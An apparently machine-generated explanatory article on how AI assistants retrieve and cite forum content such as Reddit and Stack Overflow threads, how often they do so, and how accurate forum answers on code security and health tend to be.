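# How retrieving live forum content affects the truthfulness of AI assistant answers

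## What does it mean for an assistant to answer from a forum?

An AI assistant is a system that answers questions in prose, such as a chatbot or the AI summary above many pages of search results. Most assistants can search the web before they answer. Some of what they find is forum content, meaning posts and comments that ordinary users write on discussion sites such as Reddit or question-and-answer sites such as the programming site Stack Overflow. An assistant answers from a forum when it fetches this content after the user asks a question, which researchers call retrieval, and bases part of its answer on it.

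Forums hold practical knowledge that official pages leave out, such as which department of a phone company can waive a fee. They also hold guesses, jokes and outdated advice, so retrieving from them could make answers more or less truthful. Many studies count the broader category of user-generated content, which also includes wikis, videos and social media posts, so their figures don't show forum use alone. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) found that 12.1% of the citations in Google's Gemini Deep Research pointed to user-generated content, a category that included Wikipedia as well as Reddit.

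### How a forum orders its posts

Suppose a customer of Norvale Broadband, an invented provider, is eleven months into a two-year contract and wants to leave. She posts "How do I cancel this internet contract?" on Reddit. Her post starts a thread, which branches like a tree as other users comment and reply to each other's comments. Readers vote each post and comment up or down, and the forum displays its score, which is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes.

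Score and age determine what a visitor sees first. The ranking code that Reddit once released as open source added the base-10 logarithm of a post's score to its submission time divided by 45,000 seconds. A post therefore needed ten times the score to rank equally with one submitted twelve and a half hours later. Comments within a thread have their own sort orders, and a correction normally sits one level below the comment it corrects, so a reader who skims only the top level will miss it.

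Stack Overflow also lets the person who asked a question tick one reply as the accepted answer, the one that solved their problem. The tick shows that the asker was satisfied at the time, but nobody has to have checked that the answer is correct.

Moderators, mostly volunteers, remove posts, pin comments and enforce their community's rules. Reddit's communities, called subreddits, differ a good deal. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (Goyal, Wang and Chandrasekharan, 2026), an audit of Reddit's own assistant, took its questions from twenty subreddits, including r/legaladvice, r/auslegal (for Australian law) and r/personalfinanceindia. All twenty accept posts from any member, with or without credentials. A reply about cancellation rights that is correct in r/auslegal can be wrong for a customer in Ohio.

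### From the question to the answer

When the Norvale customer puts the same question to an assistant, the model usually decides whether to search. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool*, the company's model Claude searches for information such as current prices and facts about particular companies that may have changed, but answers directly on established facts, mathematics and coding concepts. A broadband company's cancellation policy therefore calls for a search, while a textbook programming question may not, so some of the best material on Stack Overflow probably reaches answers only through training. OpenAI's *Web search* guide describes the model making a similar choice, except in an older interface that always searches before answering.

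The model then writes a search query. "This internet contract" is useless to a search engine, so the model has to fill in the provider's name from the conversation. It may also split the question into separate searches for Norvale's early termination fee and its notice period, and perhaps one more with the word "reddit" in it. *Web search in Latin America* (2026) explains that language models do not index the web themselves and often send such searches to the interfaces of existing search engines. Those engines' rankings therefore determine much of what an assistant can find. Anthropic says a single fact usually takes one to three searches and a comparison takes ten or more. A deep-research agent runs many searches for one question, then writes a long report with citations.

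The search engine returns a ranked list of results. For Norvale, the list might include the company's help page, a regulator's guide to contract law, a price-comparison site and a Reddit thread from 2023. Developers can exclude whole sites from this list. In OpenAI's sample code for a question about the diabetes drug semaglutide, the settings allow five medical domains and block reddit.com, quora.com and wikipedia.org.

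Each result comes with a snippet, which *Snippet-Driven Supply Chain Discovery with LLMs* (2026) describes as short text that depends on the query and helps users judge whether a page is relevant. The model can then open the page or answer from the snippet alone.

### Snippet or full page

In *Retrieved but Not Read*, Walters, Chen and Toni (2026) asked models with web search about 225 facts that had changed after the models' training ended, such as which club a footballer plays for. GPT-5.6 Luna, the lightest of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, opened no page in 53.6% of its search episodes when it used its own search tool. With a fixed set of results, the share of episodes with no page opened ranged from 2.6% to 76.0% across seven model configurations. Answers based only on snippets were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. The cited page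 contradicted the answer in 6.4% of snippet-only cases, compared with 2.3% when the model had opened the page.

Those rates alone don't show that shallow reading causes the errors, since models may skip the page on harder questions. Another of their tests gives stronger evidence. On 50 claims about sport, the open model gemma-4-31b endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the right page itself, and never when the researchers put the same page into its prompt. The smaller qwen3-8b improved less, with failures falling from 16 to 8 out of 49.

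Most of these facts came from Wikipedia, company filings and drug labels, so any conclusion about forum threads is an inference. There is reason to expect worse results from threads, because the right answer may be in the fourth comment or in a reply that corrects the first. A footballer's current club, by comparison, is usually in the first line of his Wikipedia article. The snippet for the Norvale thread might read "just give 30 days' notice, they don't charge anything", while someone replying a year later reports a $180 bill.

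A model that opens a thread may not receive all of it. Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* truncates text beyond a length the developer can set, and it does not support sites rendered in the browser with JavaScript, which many forums use to load the later comments in a long thread.

Many systems also cut pages into passages and give the model only those that best match the query. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), for example, retrieved three 100-word passages per search. Selecting passages can improve answers considerably. *Semantics Delivery Network* (2026) compared ways to fill a fixed budget of tokens (words or parts of words) when answering questions from noisy web pages. At budgets from 256 to 6,144 tokens, selected passages gave answers 3.5 to 8.2 percentage points more accurate than whole pages did, and they beat snippets at every budget tested. Selection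 may work badly on threads, though, because the query "cancel without fee" best matches a comment that uses those words and hardly matches a reply that says only "not true anymore".

Then the model writes its answer and attaches links. OpenAI separates the citations in the text from the full list of URLs the model consulted, which is often longer. A forum thread can therefore influence an answer that doesn't link to it.

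### Training text and retrieved text

Forum text also reaches models by an older route, as part of the enormous amount of text that developers train them on before release. DW's *Reddit, OpenAI strike deal to use forums to feed ChatGPT* (2024) described deals for both routes. One let Google's parent company train models on Reddit data, and the other gave ChatGPT real-time access to it.

Training on a forum thread changes the model's internal numbers, but what the model retains has no link, date or score attached, so readers cannot trace an answer back to the post behind it. Retrieval adds the forum text to the model's input alongside the question, without changing those numbers, and includes a link that readers can open.

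A closed-book answer is one that an assistant gives from training alone. Such answers are poor for things that change. In the test by Walters and colleagues, Luna got 24 of 103 open questions right without search, while 93.5% of its answers were right with search. The test used facts that had changed after training, so this gap is close to the largest one could expect. Live forum content affects answers through retrieval, but an experiment that switches search off does not remove the influence of forums, because the model still retains what it learned from forum text in training.

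### What "live" means

Live forum content is rarely fully current, because a search engine stores a copy of each page it visits and answers later searches from that copy. The delay may be minutes for a busy thread or a direct data feed, and weeks for an old thread that the search engine seldom revisits.

Products differ in whether they use live content by default. OpenAI's *Web search* settings for agents default to a "live" mode and also offer a "cached" mode that searches only saved content. Amazon Web Services' *Web Search* serves both search results and pages from a stored snapshot unless the developer changes the setting. Anthropic warns that a page its tool has just fetched may not be the latest version.

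An old copy of a thread lacks the newest replies and shows old scores. Goyal and colleagues repeated their queries about five hours apart because, over days or weeks, new comments and votes would have altered the index they were testing.

Some companies get posts directly from Reddit. OpenAI announced a partnership that includes Reddit's Data API, a feed of posts that the two companies describe as real-time and structured, and Google's *An expanded partnership with Reddit* announced access to the same feed. Reddit is restricting access for others. It will end its RSS feeds, a simple format for following new posts, on November 13, 2026, and block unregistered bots from January 12, 2027. Rijo's *Reddit to halt public Data API access in March 2027* (2026) reported that public access to the API will end that month. Existing agreements will continue, according to MediaPost's *Reddit Ending Data-Scraping,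 Will Keep Existing Agreements* (2026). Fischer's *Reddit moves to logged-in experience as AI eats search* (2026) reported that Reddit is also becoming a site mainly for logged-in users, though people who arrive from a search engine will still see the linked page. How recent the threads an assistant retrieves are will probably depend more and more on whether its maker has a contract with Reddit.

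### Accuracy, citation support and calibration

Suppose the assistant tells the Norvale customer that she can cancel at any time without a fee if she gives 30 days' notice, and links to the 2023 thread. A comment in that thread, with a score of 41, does give that advice. But Norvale's contract sets a cancellation fee of $15 for every remaining month, so the answer is false even though the assistant cited the thread accurately.

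Accuracy is the share of answers, or of claims in them, that are true. An answer has citation support if the cited page contains what the answer attributes to it. The Norvale answer is inaccurate even though the cited page supports it. Sometimes an assistant instead gives the correct fee but links to a page that never mentions it.

Official pages can mislead in the same way as forum posts. Walters and colleagues asked Luna, in a prompt dated August 8, 2026, whether Alex Chriss was PayPal's chief executive. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1, but Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none and confirmed that Chriss held the job, linking to an outdated article on PayPal's own site.

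Readers do not reliably notice when a citation fails to support a claim. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) collected around 12,000 votes from people who compared answers by assistants with search. The number of citations influenced their votes even when the cited text did not directly support the claim.

Accuracy depends on what counts as the claim. If the assistant had written that one Reddit user reports paying no fee, the sentence would have been true, provided somebody posted that. A grader who checks sentences would pass it, but one who asks whether the customer now believes something true about her contract might not. That choice can shift accuracy figures for answers from forums a lot. The treatment of refusals also matters. Walters and colleagues leave them out of their accuracy figure, so declining a hard question doesn't lower a model's score.

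Calibration is the match between how confident answers are and how often they are right. Of a hundred answers that an assistant gives with 80% confidence, about eighty should be true. The usual summary is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort $N$ answers into bins by confidence, take the gap in each bin $b$ between the share of correct answers and the average confidence, and weight each gap by the number of answers $n_b$ in the bin:

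$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

Suppose an assistant's 100 answers fall into two bins. It gives 60 answers with 90% confidence, of which 45 (75%) are right, and 40 answers with 60% confidence, of which 26 (65%) are right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11. The assistant is overconfident in the first bin and slightly underconfident in the second, but these gaps don't cancel because the formula uses their absolute values. An assistant can have a low error without being useful. If it gave every one of these answers 71% confidence, its error would be zero, because 71 of the 100 are right, but users couldn't tell from the confidence which answers to trust.

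Assistants seldom state their confidence as a percentage unless asked. Researchers have to request a percentage or estimate confidence from the model's internal probabilities or from words such as "probably", and the estimates may differ.

Retrieval can make an assistant more accurate but worse calibrated. Suppose an assistant is right 70% of the time and 70% confident in every answer. Search raises its accuracy to 80%, but the firm tone of the threads it reads raises its confidence to 95%, so its calibration error goes from 0 to 0.15. Testing whether this happens with real forum text requires a study that records confidence as well as correctness. Walters and colleagues recorded answers and citations in detail, but not confidence.

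## How often do assistants draw on forums, and for which questions?

Most studies of forum use count Reddit, and their estimates range from none of an assistant's sources to about an eighth of the pages it cites. Much of the disagreement arises because some studies counted every page a system retrieved, while others counted only the links it showed to users. The studies also tested different products with different questions, and the shares can change within a week.

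Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed count of how often assistants draw on forums. Their 176 questions cover eleven topics, including cancelling Comcast and Amazon services, choosing antivirus software and finding a good brunch. They picked topics where advice from ordinary people is useful and worth manipulating, so assistants probably drew on forums more often than they would for an average question. Three of the deep-research agents they ran are open, so anyone can log their searches, but for the two commercial agents the researchers could see only the links in the finished reports.

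| Agent | User-generated content, % of pages retrieved | User-generated content, % of pages cited | Reddit alone, % of pages cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM (open) | 16.7 | 16.9 | 12.3 |
| STORM (open) | 18.7 | 18.6 | 12.3 |
| OmniThink (open) | 23.4 | 18.9 | 8.9 |
| Gemini Deep Research | unknown | 12.1 | 7.0 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | unknown | 0.4 | 0.4 at most |

The last column shows each agent's user-generated share multiplied by Reddit's part of it, which comes closest to measuring forum use. The wider user-generated category covers eight platforms, including YouTube, which supplied 32% of Gemini's user-generated citations and 41% of OmniThink's. Counting YouTube overstates forum use, while leaving out Stack Overflow and company support forums understates it.

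The figure is higher for political questions, but it covers a still broader category. In *Exposing Citation Vulnerabilities in Generative Engines*, Mochizuki, Komatsu and colleagues (2025) collected 4,200 answers about parties in Japan and the United States from GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini Flash 2.0. About 30% of the citations went to places where anyone can publish after registering, such as Reddit, X and personal blogs. That 30% includes blogs and X posts, so the forum share must be lower. The parties' own websites supplied 60 to 65% of citations in the Japanese answers and 25 to 45% in the American ones.

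### Pages retrieved and pages cited

Many of the other figures come from vendors that sell tools for tracking how often assistants mention a brand. Their samples are enormous, but they choose prompts to suit their own purposes and customers. The programmer Simon Willison, in *ChatGPT search now uses the site:operator at scale* (2026), notes that one vendor, Promptwatch, publishes its reports as marketing and that its numbers reflect only the prompts it tracks. He still finds the numbers credible hints about product changes that users can't otherwise see.

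How much OpenAI's models appear to rely on Reddit depends on whether one counts the pages they retrieve or the pages they cite. In *No, AI doesn't prefer Reddit. Search does*, by the vendor Dejan, Reddit appeared in the results of 76% of the models' searches, with about eight Reddit pages each time. Over six months, the models retrieved 491,024 Reddit pages and cited 3,012 of them, or 0.61%, compared with 12.85% of all retrieved pages. Reddit made up 19.5% of the pages they retrieved and 0.93% of the pages they cited.

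Ahrefs, another vendor, found a similar gap in 1.4 million ChatGPT prompts. Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Often Retrieves But Rarely Cites Reddit Pages, Data Shows* reports that ChatGPT cited about half of all the pages it retrieved but only 1.93% of those from a dedicated Reddit source. That figure excludes Reddit pages found through ordinary web search, which ChatGPT could still cite.

A retrieval log records which threads were among the model's results, but the answer might have been the same without them. Testing this would require removing the threads and comparing the answers. Ahrefs therefore went further than its data when it concluded that ChatGPT uses Reddit extensively to gauge consensus and almost never credits it. Citation counts give a minimum for how much forum text reaches the model, and for OpenAI's products the true amount could be many times larger.

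In two of the three open agents, user-generated content made up nearly the same share of citations as of retrieved pages, so the gap isn't inevitable. In the third, OmniThink, its share of citations was 4.5 percentage points lower than its share of retrieved pages.

### The search behind the model

Goyal and colleagues put 1,000 advice questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5, through OpenAI's developer interface (API). Each question came from a real Reddit post, so Reddit had a relevant thread for each. When the models could choose whether to search the web, GPT-4o-mini searched for 3.6% of the questions and GPT-5 for 20%. When the researchers made them search, none of GPT-4o-mini's 2,105 citations pointed to Reddit, and seven of GPT-5's 2,065 did. Across both conditions, 18 of 4,932 citations (0.4%) pointed to Reddit. The models cited institutions such as the US tax authority,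 Britain's health service and the Mayo Clinic far more often.

The search step seems to affect how often an assistant cites forums more than the model does. GPT-4o-mini also wrote the reports of the three open agents in the table, and Reddit supplied 9 to 12% of their citations. Those agents gave it results from Google, while Goyal and colleagues used OpenAI's search tool. The questions also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the search step.

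In *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, Mochizuki and Noguchi (2026) similarly found from 3,861 political answers that when an assistant cited few party websites, its search results had tended to contain few of them. Adding a profile of the user's political views and knowledge to the prompt made little difference to the kinds of source the assistant cited.

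How often assistants cite forums also varies by company. In Dejan's data, Reddit pages made up about 2% of the 697,768 sources that Google's models cited, more than any other site except YouTube. None of the 139,601 sources for Anthropic's models between May and July 2026 were Reddit pages, and Dejan believes the search tool never returned any.

Vendors who track consumer apps mostly report higher shares than researchers who use OpenAI's API. Axios' *Brands turn to Reddit as AI makes it impossible to ignore* (2025) reported Profound's figures for Reddit's share of citations, which were 6.3% in Perplexity, 2.3% in Google's AI Overviews and 1.2% in ChatGPT. Axios' *Reddit fades from ChatGPT citations* (2026) gave Promptwatch's figure of 3.83% for ChatGPT Search in July 2026. The vendors' prompts also differ from the researchers' questions, so the gap isn't entirely due to the difference between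 apps and the API. Still, a study that uses only the API may well underestimate how often ordinary users see forum links.

*Reddit in AI search*, an analysis of 30 million sources by the vendor Peec AI, ranked Reddit first or second on all five assistants it tested in March 2026. Reddit can rank this high with a share of only a few percent because assistants spread their links over many sites. In Profound's data, Reddit ranked second in ChatGPT with a 1.2% share.

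None of these percentages is a share of answers. If a typical answer has four links, a 3.83% share of links means about fifteen Reddit links per hundred answers. Many answers have no links. Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, ran 55,936 queries through consumer interfaces and found that 82% of Grok's answers and 38% of Gemini's cited no website. Promptwatch's *Top ChatGPT Citations by Domain* covers only answers for which ChatGPT searched the web.

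### Which questions lead to forums

The Norvale customer's question is the kind that leads an assistant to search Reddit. For questions about cancelling Comcast, the STORM agent retrieved 48 user-generated pages that each came up for at least two differently worded questions. For weight-loss supplements, it retrieved only one such page. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is probably because health authorities and similar sites dominate those results. These figures are counts of recurring pages, not shares of all the pages retrieved.

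A search marketer writing in Search Engine Journal saw the same division in ChatGPT's own queries. ChatGPT relied heavily on Reddit for opinions and product reviews, but appeared to rely more on authoritative sites, often government ones, for questions about health or money.

ChatGPT sometimes chooses a specific subreddit before it searches. Mohanadasan (2026) captured its traffic while it answered a question about selling on Whatnot, a live-selling marketplace. *ChatGPT Searches Individual Subreddits By Name* reports that it searched r/whatnotapp by name and accepted threads up to ten years old. *ChatGPT searched one subreddit by name* (Fernandez, 2026) reports that 48 of the 71 pages it retrieved were Reddit threads, and that six of the answer's eight citations were to r/whatnotapp. Four days earlier, on the same account, ChatGPT had retrieved 221 pages for a question about live-chat software.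 Of those pages, 84 were from Reddit, but none of the answer's eleven citations were.

Mohanadasan guesses that sellers' practical knowledge of Whatnot exists only in that subreddit, while live-chat software has plenty of documentation and comparison sites. Two conversations on one account can't establish that, though it fits the pattern in the Comcast and supplement questions. If he is right, forum links appear mainly where there is little else to cite, and those answers would also be the hardest to check against an official source.

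Peec AI reports that in non-English markets, 40 to 73% of the Reddit citations in Google's AI products point to pages that Reddit has machine-translated. Someone asking in German about cancelling a contract may therefore get advice that an American wrote about American companies.

### Two sudden falls

In September 2025, several vendors saw Reddit's share of ChatGPT citations fall sharply within a few weeks. They disagreed about the size of the drop, and Profound recorded only a decline from 1.8% in June to 1.2% in October. Around September 10, Google had removed a setting that let data providers fetch up to 100 results per request. Search Engine Journal's *Why Reddit’s ChatGPT Citation Drop Isn’t Fully Explained* reports growth adviser Kevin Indig's argument that this probably cut off the lower-ranked results where Reddit threads often appear.

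One weakness in his explanation is that Wikipedia's citations fell at the same time, according to a study by the vendor Semrush that the marketing firm Stan Ventures describes. Wikipedia usually ranks near the top of Google's results, so losing the lower-ranked results should hardly have affected it. Reddit's citations later recovered, according to Mohanadasan's *Reddit fell out of ChatGPT's citations, not out of the model* (2026).

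The second fall came in August 2026. Promptwatch's figure for Reddit's share of links dropped from an average of 3.83% between July 18 and August 7 to 0.52% between August 14 and 17, a decline of 86%. At four links per answer, Reddit links fell from about fifteen per hundred answers to two. Axios reported that over the same period, Reddit citations fell by 11% in Google's AI Overviews and 31% in its AI Mode.

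In Promptwatch's data, the proportion of ChatGPT queries restricted to a single website jumped from 0.37% to 16.8% on August 8. A query restricted to another site can't return a Reddit thread, so this change could explain part of the fall in Reddit's share. But the dates fit only loosely. Reddit's share slipped from nearly 4% to around 2.5% that day, then dropped more steeply six days later, when the proportion of single-site queries was steady.

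Other vendors don't agree that the searches changed on August 8. Dejan captured 196,692 queries by OpenAI models and found no jump that day, with 0.14% of the August queries restricted to one site. Peec AI's *ChatGPT site-operator fan-outs* had already put the share at about 43% in July for GPT-5.6 Luna. In that analysis, 84% of the restricted searches went to brands' own websites, and Reddit accounted for 71% of the rest. Dejan suspects that the type of prompt explains its disagreement with Promptwatch. If so, a vendor's trend line may partly reflect how the vendor writes its prompts.

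There are other possible explanations. Reddit began requiring a login on its older site in July. Another search marketer found that Bing, which he believes supplies ChatGPT's results, had stopped ranking Reddit for ordinary commercial queries. OpenAI may also have decided that forums were hurting accuracy, since on August 6 it announced an update to make GPT-5.6 Sol "more reliable with facts". However, Willison looked for an instruction discouraging Reddit in ChatGPT's leaked system prompts, the standing instructions that OpenAI gives the model, and found none. Promptwatch has not ruled out a fault in its data collection.

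Other sources' shares can drop as Reddit's did. Crowe (2026), in *ChatGPT citation drops look like unannounced Google core updates*, reported in November that ChatGPT's citations to major publishers had fallen by up to 90% while their Google rankings held steady. An experiment on forum content therefore needs to record the date and the pages retrieved, because the same question may return different sources a week later.

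### Licences and lawsuits

Contracts partly determine what each assistant can search. 404 Media's *Google Is the Only Search Engine That Works on Reddit Now* reported that Bing, DuckDuckGo and other search engines stopped showing full Reddit results after Google's agreement with Reddit. 404 Media put Google's payment at $60 million. Mohanadasan points out that the May 2024 announcement of OpenAI's agreement with Reddit doesn't say whether OpenAI trains models on the posts it receives.

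A licence doesn't guarantee citations. OpenAI has a licence from Reddit, but its models cited fewer than 1% of the Reddit pages they retrieved in Dejan's data. Reddit is suing Perplexity, which had the highest Reddit share in Profound's figures. The Japanese trade site Media Innovation reported in August that a US federal judge had refused to dismiss most of Reddit's case against Perplexity and others. A central issue is whether the US copyright rule against bypassing technical protections applies.

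In August 2025, Reddit also said it would block the Internet Archive from saving most of its pages because AI companies had scraped Reddit posts from the archive, according to a Verge report that Willison quoted. The block makes it harder for researchers to check what a thread contained on the day an assistant retrieved it.

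## When are forum answers correct?

How much a retrieved thread helps an assistant depends first on whether its posts are correct. Studies that graded forum posts have reached very different results. *Accuracy and self correction of information received from an internet breast cancer list* (Esquivel, Meric-Bernstam and Bernstam, 2006) found that 10 of 4,600 messages (0.2%) were false or misleading. *How Reliable is the Crowdsourced Knowledge of Security Implementation?* (Chen, Fischer and colleagues, 2019) found that 45% of a sample of Java answers on Stack Overflow were insecure.

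Programmers may well make mistakes about encryption more often than patients do about cancer, but the graders also counted errors differently. The clinicians ignored anything phrased as an opinion or a question, and they calculated the error rate over all messages, including those that made no medical claim. The security researchers counted an answer as insecure if any piece of code in it was insecure.

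### Code that works but is insecure

Answers about security are convenient to grade because a reviewer can check posted code against written rules. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) collected 1,360 code snippets from answers about Android that appeared to involve security. Two reviewers labelled the snippets, and a third helped to settle disagreements. They called a snippet insecure only if it was plainly dangerous to paste into an app, for example because it used a broken cipher or a fixed encryption key. By that lenient rule, 420 snippets (31%) were insecure. About 340 of the rest turned out to have nothing to do with security, such as code that hashes data only to organise it. Excluding those, roughly 41% were insecure.

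Chen and colleagues took Java answers from the whole site but kept only code that recurs in at least two posts, which readers see more often than one-off code. They labelled it by hand with rules based on Fischer's, some of them stricter, and found 644 of 1,429 answers insecure. Dividing each study's counts by type of code gives these shares:

| Type of code | Insecure, % of Android snippets (Fischer and colleagues) | Insecure, % of Java answers (Chen and colleagues) |
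|---|---|---|
| Encrypted connections (SSL/TLS) | 64 | 70 |
| Encryption with a shared key | 84 | 46 |
| Public-key encryption | 22 | 6 |
| Random numbers | 97 | 48 |
| Hashing | 4 | 29 |

The two studies' results are close only for encrypted connections. Each study's random-number figure is based on about thirty examples. For hashing, Chen's stricter rules probably explain some of the gap, since Chen's team rejected code that used the ageing SHA-1 function and Fischer's accepted it. A single "error rate for Stack Overflow" would hide the small samples and the differences in results and rules.

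The mistake with encrypted connections shows how bad advice survives on a site full of competent people. When an app connects to a server, it checks the server's certificate, a signed file that proves the server's identity. If the check fails, the app throws an error and the programmer asks for help. A common answer replaces the checking code with an empty method. The error disappears and the app connects, but it will now also connect to an impostor's server. Fischer's team found 156 snippets that did this, and none of the custom certificate checkers in their sample checked anything.

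In the largest group of near-identical insecure code that Chen's team found, there were 32 answers. One included a warning not to use the code in a finished product, and six others had a comment about the weakness. The remaining 25 had no sign of a problem. An assistant that retrieved one of the 32 at random and read all of it would have about a one in five chance of finding a warning.

Fischer's study is better known for finding that, of 1.3 million Android apps, 15.4% contained security code that matched Stack Overflow, and 97.9% of those contained an insecure snippet. This is weak evidence about the security of answers because one snippet accounts for 180,388 of the 196,403 affected apps, and about five times as many apps matched code from questions, where people post code that isn't working, as from answers.

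Both samples are also old. *Stack Overflow Meets Replication* (Jallow and Bugiel, 2025) repeated six earlier security studies on newer data from the site, and four gave significantly different results. The proportion of C and C++ snippets that were vulnerable had risen. Fischer's findings on Java encryption code still held. Jallow and Bugiel suggest that such mistakes persist because it takes a specialist to see and fix them.

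### Does the posted code run?

Most programming questions aren't about security, and the obvious way to test their answers is to run the code. In *From Query to Usable Code*, Yang, Hussain and Lopes (2016) did this with three million snippets from accepted answers. About 26% of the Python snippets and 20% of the JavaScript snippets ran as posted. Only 1% of the Java snippets and about 0.1% of the C# snippets compiled.

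An answer can be correct even if its code does not run, so the 74% figure for Python is not the share of answers that are wrong. A good reply to "why does this line crash?" may be one corrected line that runs only inside the asker's program. Java is stricter than Python about what counts as a complete program, so nearly every Java fragment fails. Code that runs can also compute the wrong thing. *Executability of Python Snippets in Stack Overflow* (2019) found that whether an answer's code ran made no significant difference to its chance of acceptance. Askers don't seem to mind fragments, probably because the explanation matters more to them.

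Another approach compares posted code with how established projects use the same functions. *Analyzing and Supporting Adaptation of Online Code Examples* (2019) cites a comparison with code on GitHub that flagged potential misuse in 31% of Stack Overflow posts, though an unusual call is only a possible sign of a bug. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), human evaluators picked the same best answer as the site for 66% of questions. None of these figures measures the share of ordinary programming answers that are correct.

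### Patients and parents

Esquivel and colleagues studied an unmoderated breast cancer mailing list with about 500 members, mainly people with the disease and their families and friends. A general practitioner read every message from sixteen weeks of 2005 and picked out 32 suspect statements. An internist and a breast cancer surgeon checked those against the medical literature, and the three of them confirmed that ten were inaccurate. Other members had corrected seven of the ten, on average four and a half hours after they were posted.

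Only one person did the first reading, so they probably missed some false statements. Even if the true number were ten times higher, only about 2% of messages would be false or misleading. The same paper cites a study that found a higher rate on an epilepsy forum, where about 6% of posts were objectively inaccurate.

Parents' forums look less reliable. *Accuracy of online discussion forums on common childhood ailments* (Farrell, 2018) compared six months of advice on BabyCenter and What to Expect with four clinical reference works. On BabyCenter, 54% of the advice agreed at least partly with the references and 16% contradicted them. On What to Expect, the figures were 47% and 6%. Part of the reason for the low agreement is that the references had no good evidence for or against about a quarter of the advice on each site, often about natural remedies.

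Of the advice that the references could confirm or contradict, 77% was right on BabyCenter and 88% on What to Expect. Across both sites, 90% of the advice on colds agreed with the references, compared with 55% of the advice on rashes. Farrell, a librarian, graded all the advice alone and notes that a physician might have helped with the judgments.

In *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums*, Cole, Watkins and Kleine (2016) had eight doctors and nine lay people grade 25 threads about HIV, diabetes and chickenpox from Reddit and the British sites Mumsnet and Patient. The graders marked each thread from 1 (best) to 5 on five criteria, including accuracy, completeness and whether a reader would act appropriately. Of 78 complete assessments, 81% fell in the top two of four bands, and Cole's team concluded that the information was of reasonably good quality.

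That reading is generous, because the second band runs up to a total of 15, which a thread gets if it earns the middle mark on everything. Only 25 of the 79 assessments (32%) averaged 2 or better. But the graders called the information somewhat or very inaccurate in only 11 assessments, and in three they thought a reader might put their health at risk.

Doctors disagreed about the quality of the same forum text. In one Mumsnet thread, a mother asked whether five months was too young to expose her baby to chickenpox on purpose. On a scale from 5 (best) to 25 (worst), one doctor gave the thread 10 and another gave it 23. Any accuracy figure based on one expert's opinion of forum advice should therefore come with a wide margin of error.

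The graders marked whole threads, but an assistant may read only a snippet or a selected passage. In the chickenpox thread, some parents saw little harm in the idea, others called it dangerous, and the mother ended by writing that the ideal age was two to six. An assistant that read only part of this thread might see the first group's views without the second's, so the thread's mark is weak evidence of how good that part is.

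Some threads are inadequate because they leave out important advice. When a Reddit user with HIV asked how others dealt with depression, a GP gave the replies low marks because nobody had suggested professional help. Someone checking each sentence against a textbook could easily have found no errors.

Other assessments have been less favorable. *Analysis of Answers to Queries among Anonymous Users with Gastroenterological Problems* judged a substantial number of pieces of advice on one forum potentially harmful, and warned that disregarding alarm symptoms can delay the diagnosis of life-threatening disease. *Nature and Diffusion of Gynecologic Cancer–Related Misinformation on Social Media* found misinformation in 34% of 1,547 medical tweets. Twitter isn't a forum, but it has the same kind of contributor. The rate was 10% for tweets about diagnosis and 83% for tweets about treatment, so most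 posts on a topic can be wrong even when the overall rate is much lower.

### Replies from verified doctors

Anyone can reply on Reddit's r/AskDocs, but its moderators check the credentials of health professionals and label their replies. For *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions* (2023), Ayers, Poliak and colleagues drew a random sample of 195 questions that verified physicians had answered in October 2022. Three health professionals rated the quality of the information in each physician's reply. By average rating, 27% of the replies were less than acceptable and 22% were good or very good.

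The raters did not score accuracy separately, so these marks are not error rates, though they are lower than one might expect from doctors. A reply could lose marks for being short, and the physicians wrote 52 words on average. One physician told someone who had splashed bleach in an eye that they would probably be fine, advised flushing the eye and gave the number for Poison Control. That reply averaged 3.33 out of 5. The raters also saw each reply next to a chatbot's answer about four times as long, which may have made the physician look careless.

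Cornelisse, Kousa and colleagues (2026), in *Development and Pilot Evaluation of a Standardized and Accessible Rubric (OMNI)*, got harsher results from the same subreddit. They took the 50 newest questions on one day in June 2025, each with its most upvoted physician reply, and four doctors rated the replies on ten qualities. On nine of the ten, at least 45% of the ratings were negative. The ten include accuracy and safety, so at least one of those was rated that badly. But the team designed the scale for AI output, and they instruct graders to start from the lowest rating and base the final rating on the most serious flaw. They did not intend the replies as a benchmark of physician performance.

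We can't generalize from either study to all forums, because both left out every reply by a layperson and every question that no physician answered. Most communities also have nothing like r/AskDocs' checks. Ayers' team chose physicians because it expected them to answer better than laypeople. That is plausible, but the team didn't test it, so the studies don't show how much the checks improve a forum.

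### What the good cases have in common

None of these studies changed one feature of a forum and measured the effect. The conditions below are inferences from comparing different forums, subjects and graders.

A forum answer is more likely to be correct if the asker can test it and the test would catch the mistake that matters. Chen and colleagues found 65 near-identical answers about logging in to Facebook from an Android app. Askers accepted only 18 of them, and most of the rest didn't solve the problem, which an asker could discover in minutes. Disabling the certificate check, however, makes the error go away, so the asker's test doesn't reveal the security problem. Tests of home remedies are often unreliable too. A cold clears up after almost any remedy, so the parent who tried it reports that it worked.

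Readers' direct experience also seems to matter. Hundreds of people on the breast cancer list had lived with the disease or cared for someone who had. Dhatariya (2006), a consultant endocrinologist, replied to that study in *Policing of information from internet breast cancer list*. He objected that breast cancer is common and gets plenty of media attention, while he had seen a vast amount of ignorance about rarer conditions. His evidence is anecdotal, but it fits the Java encryption code, where many people have used the functions but few understand how they fail.

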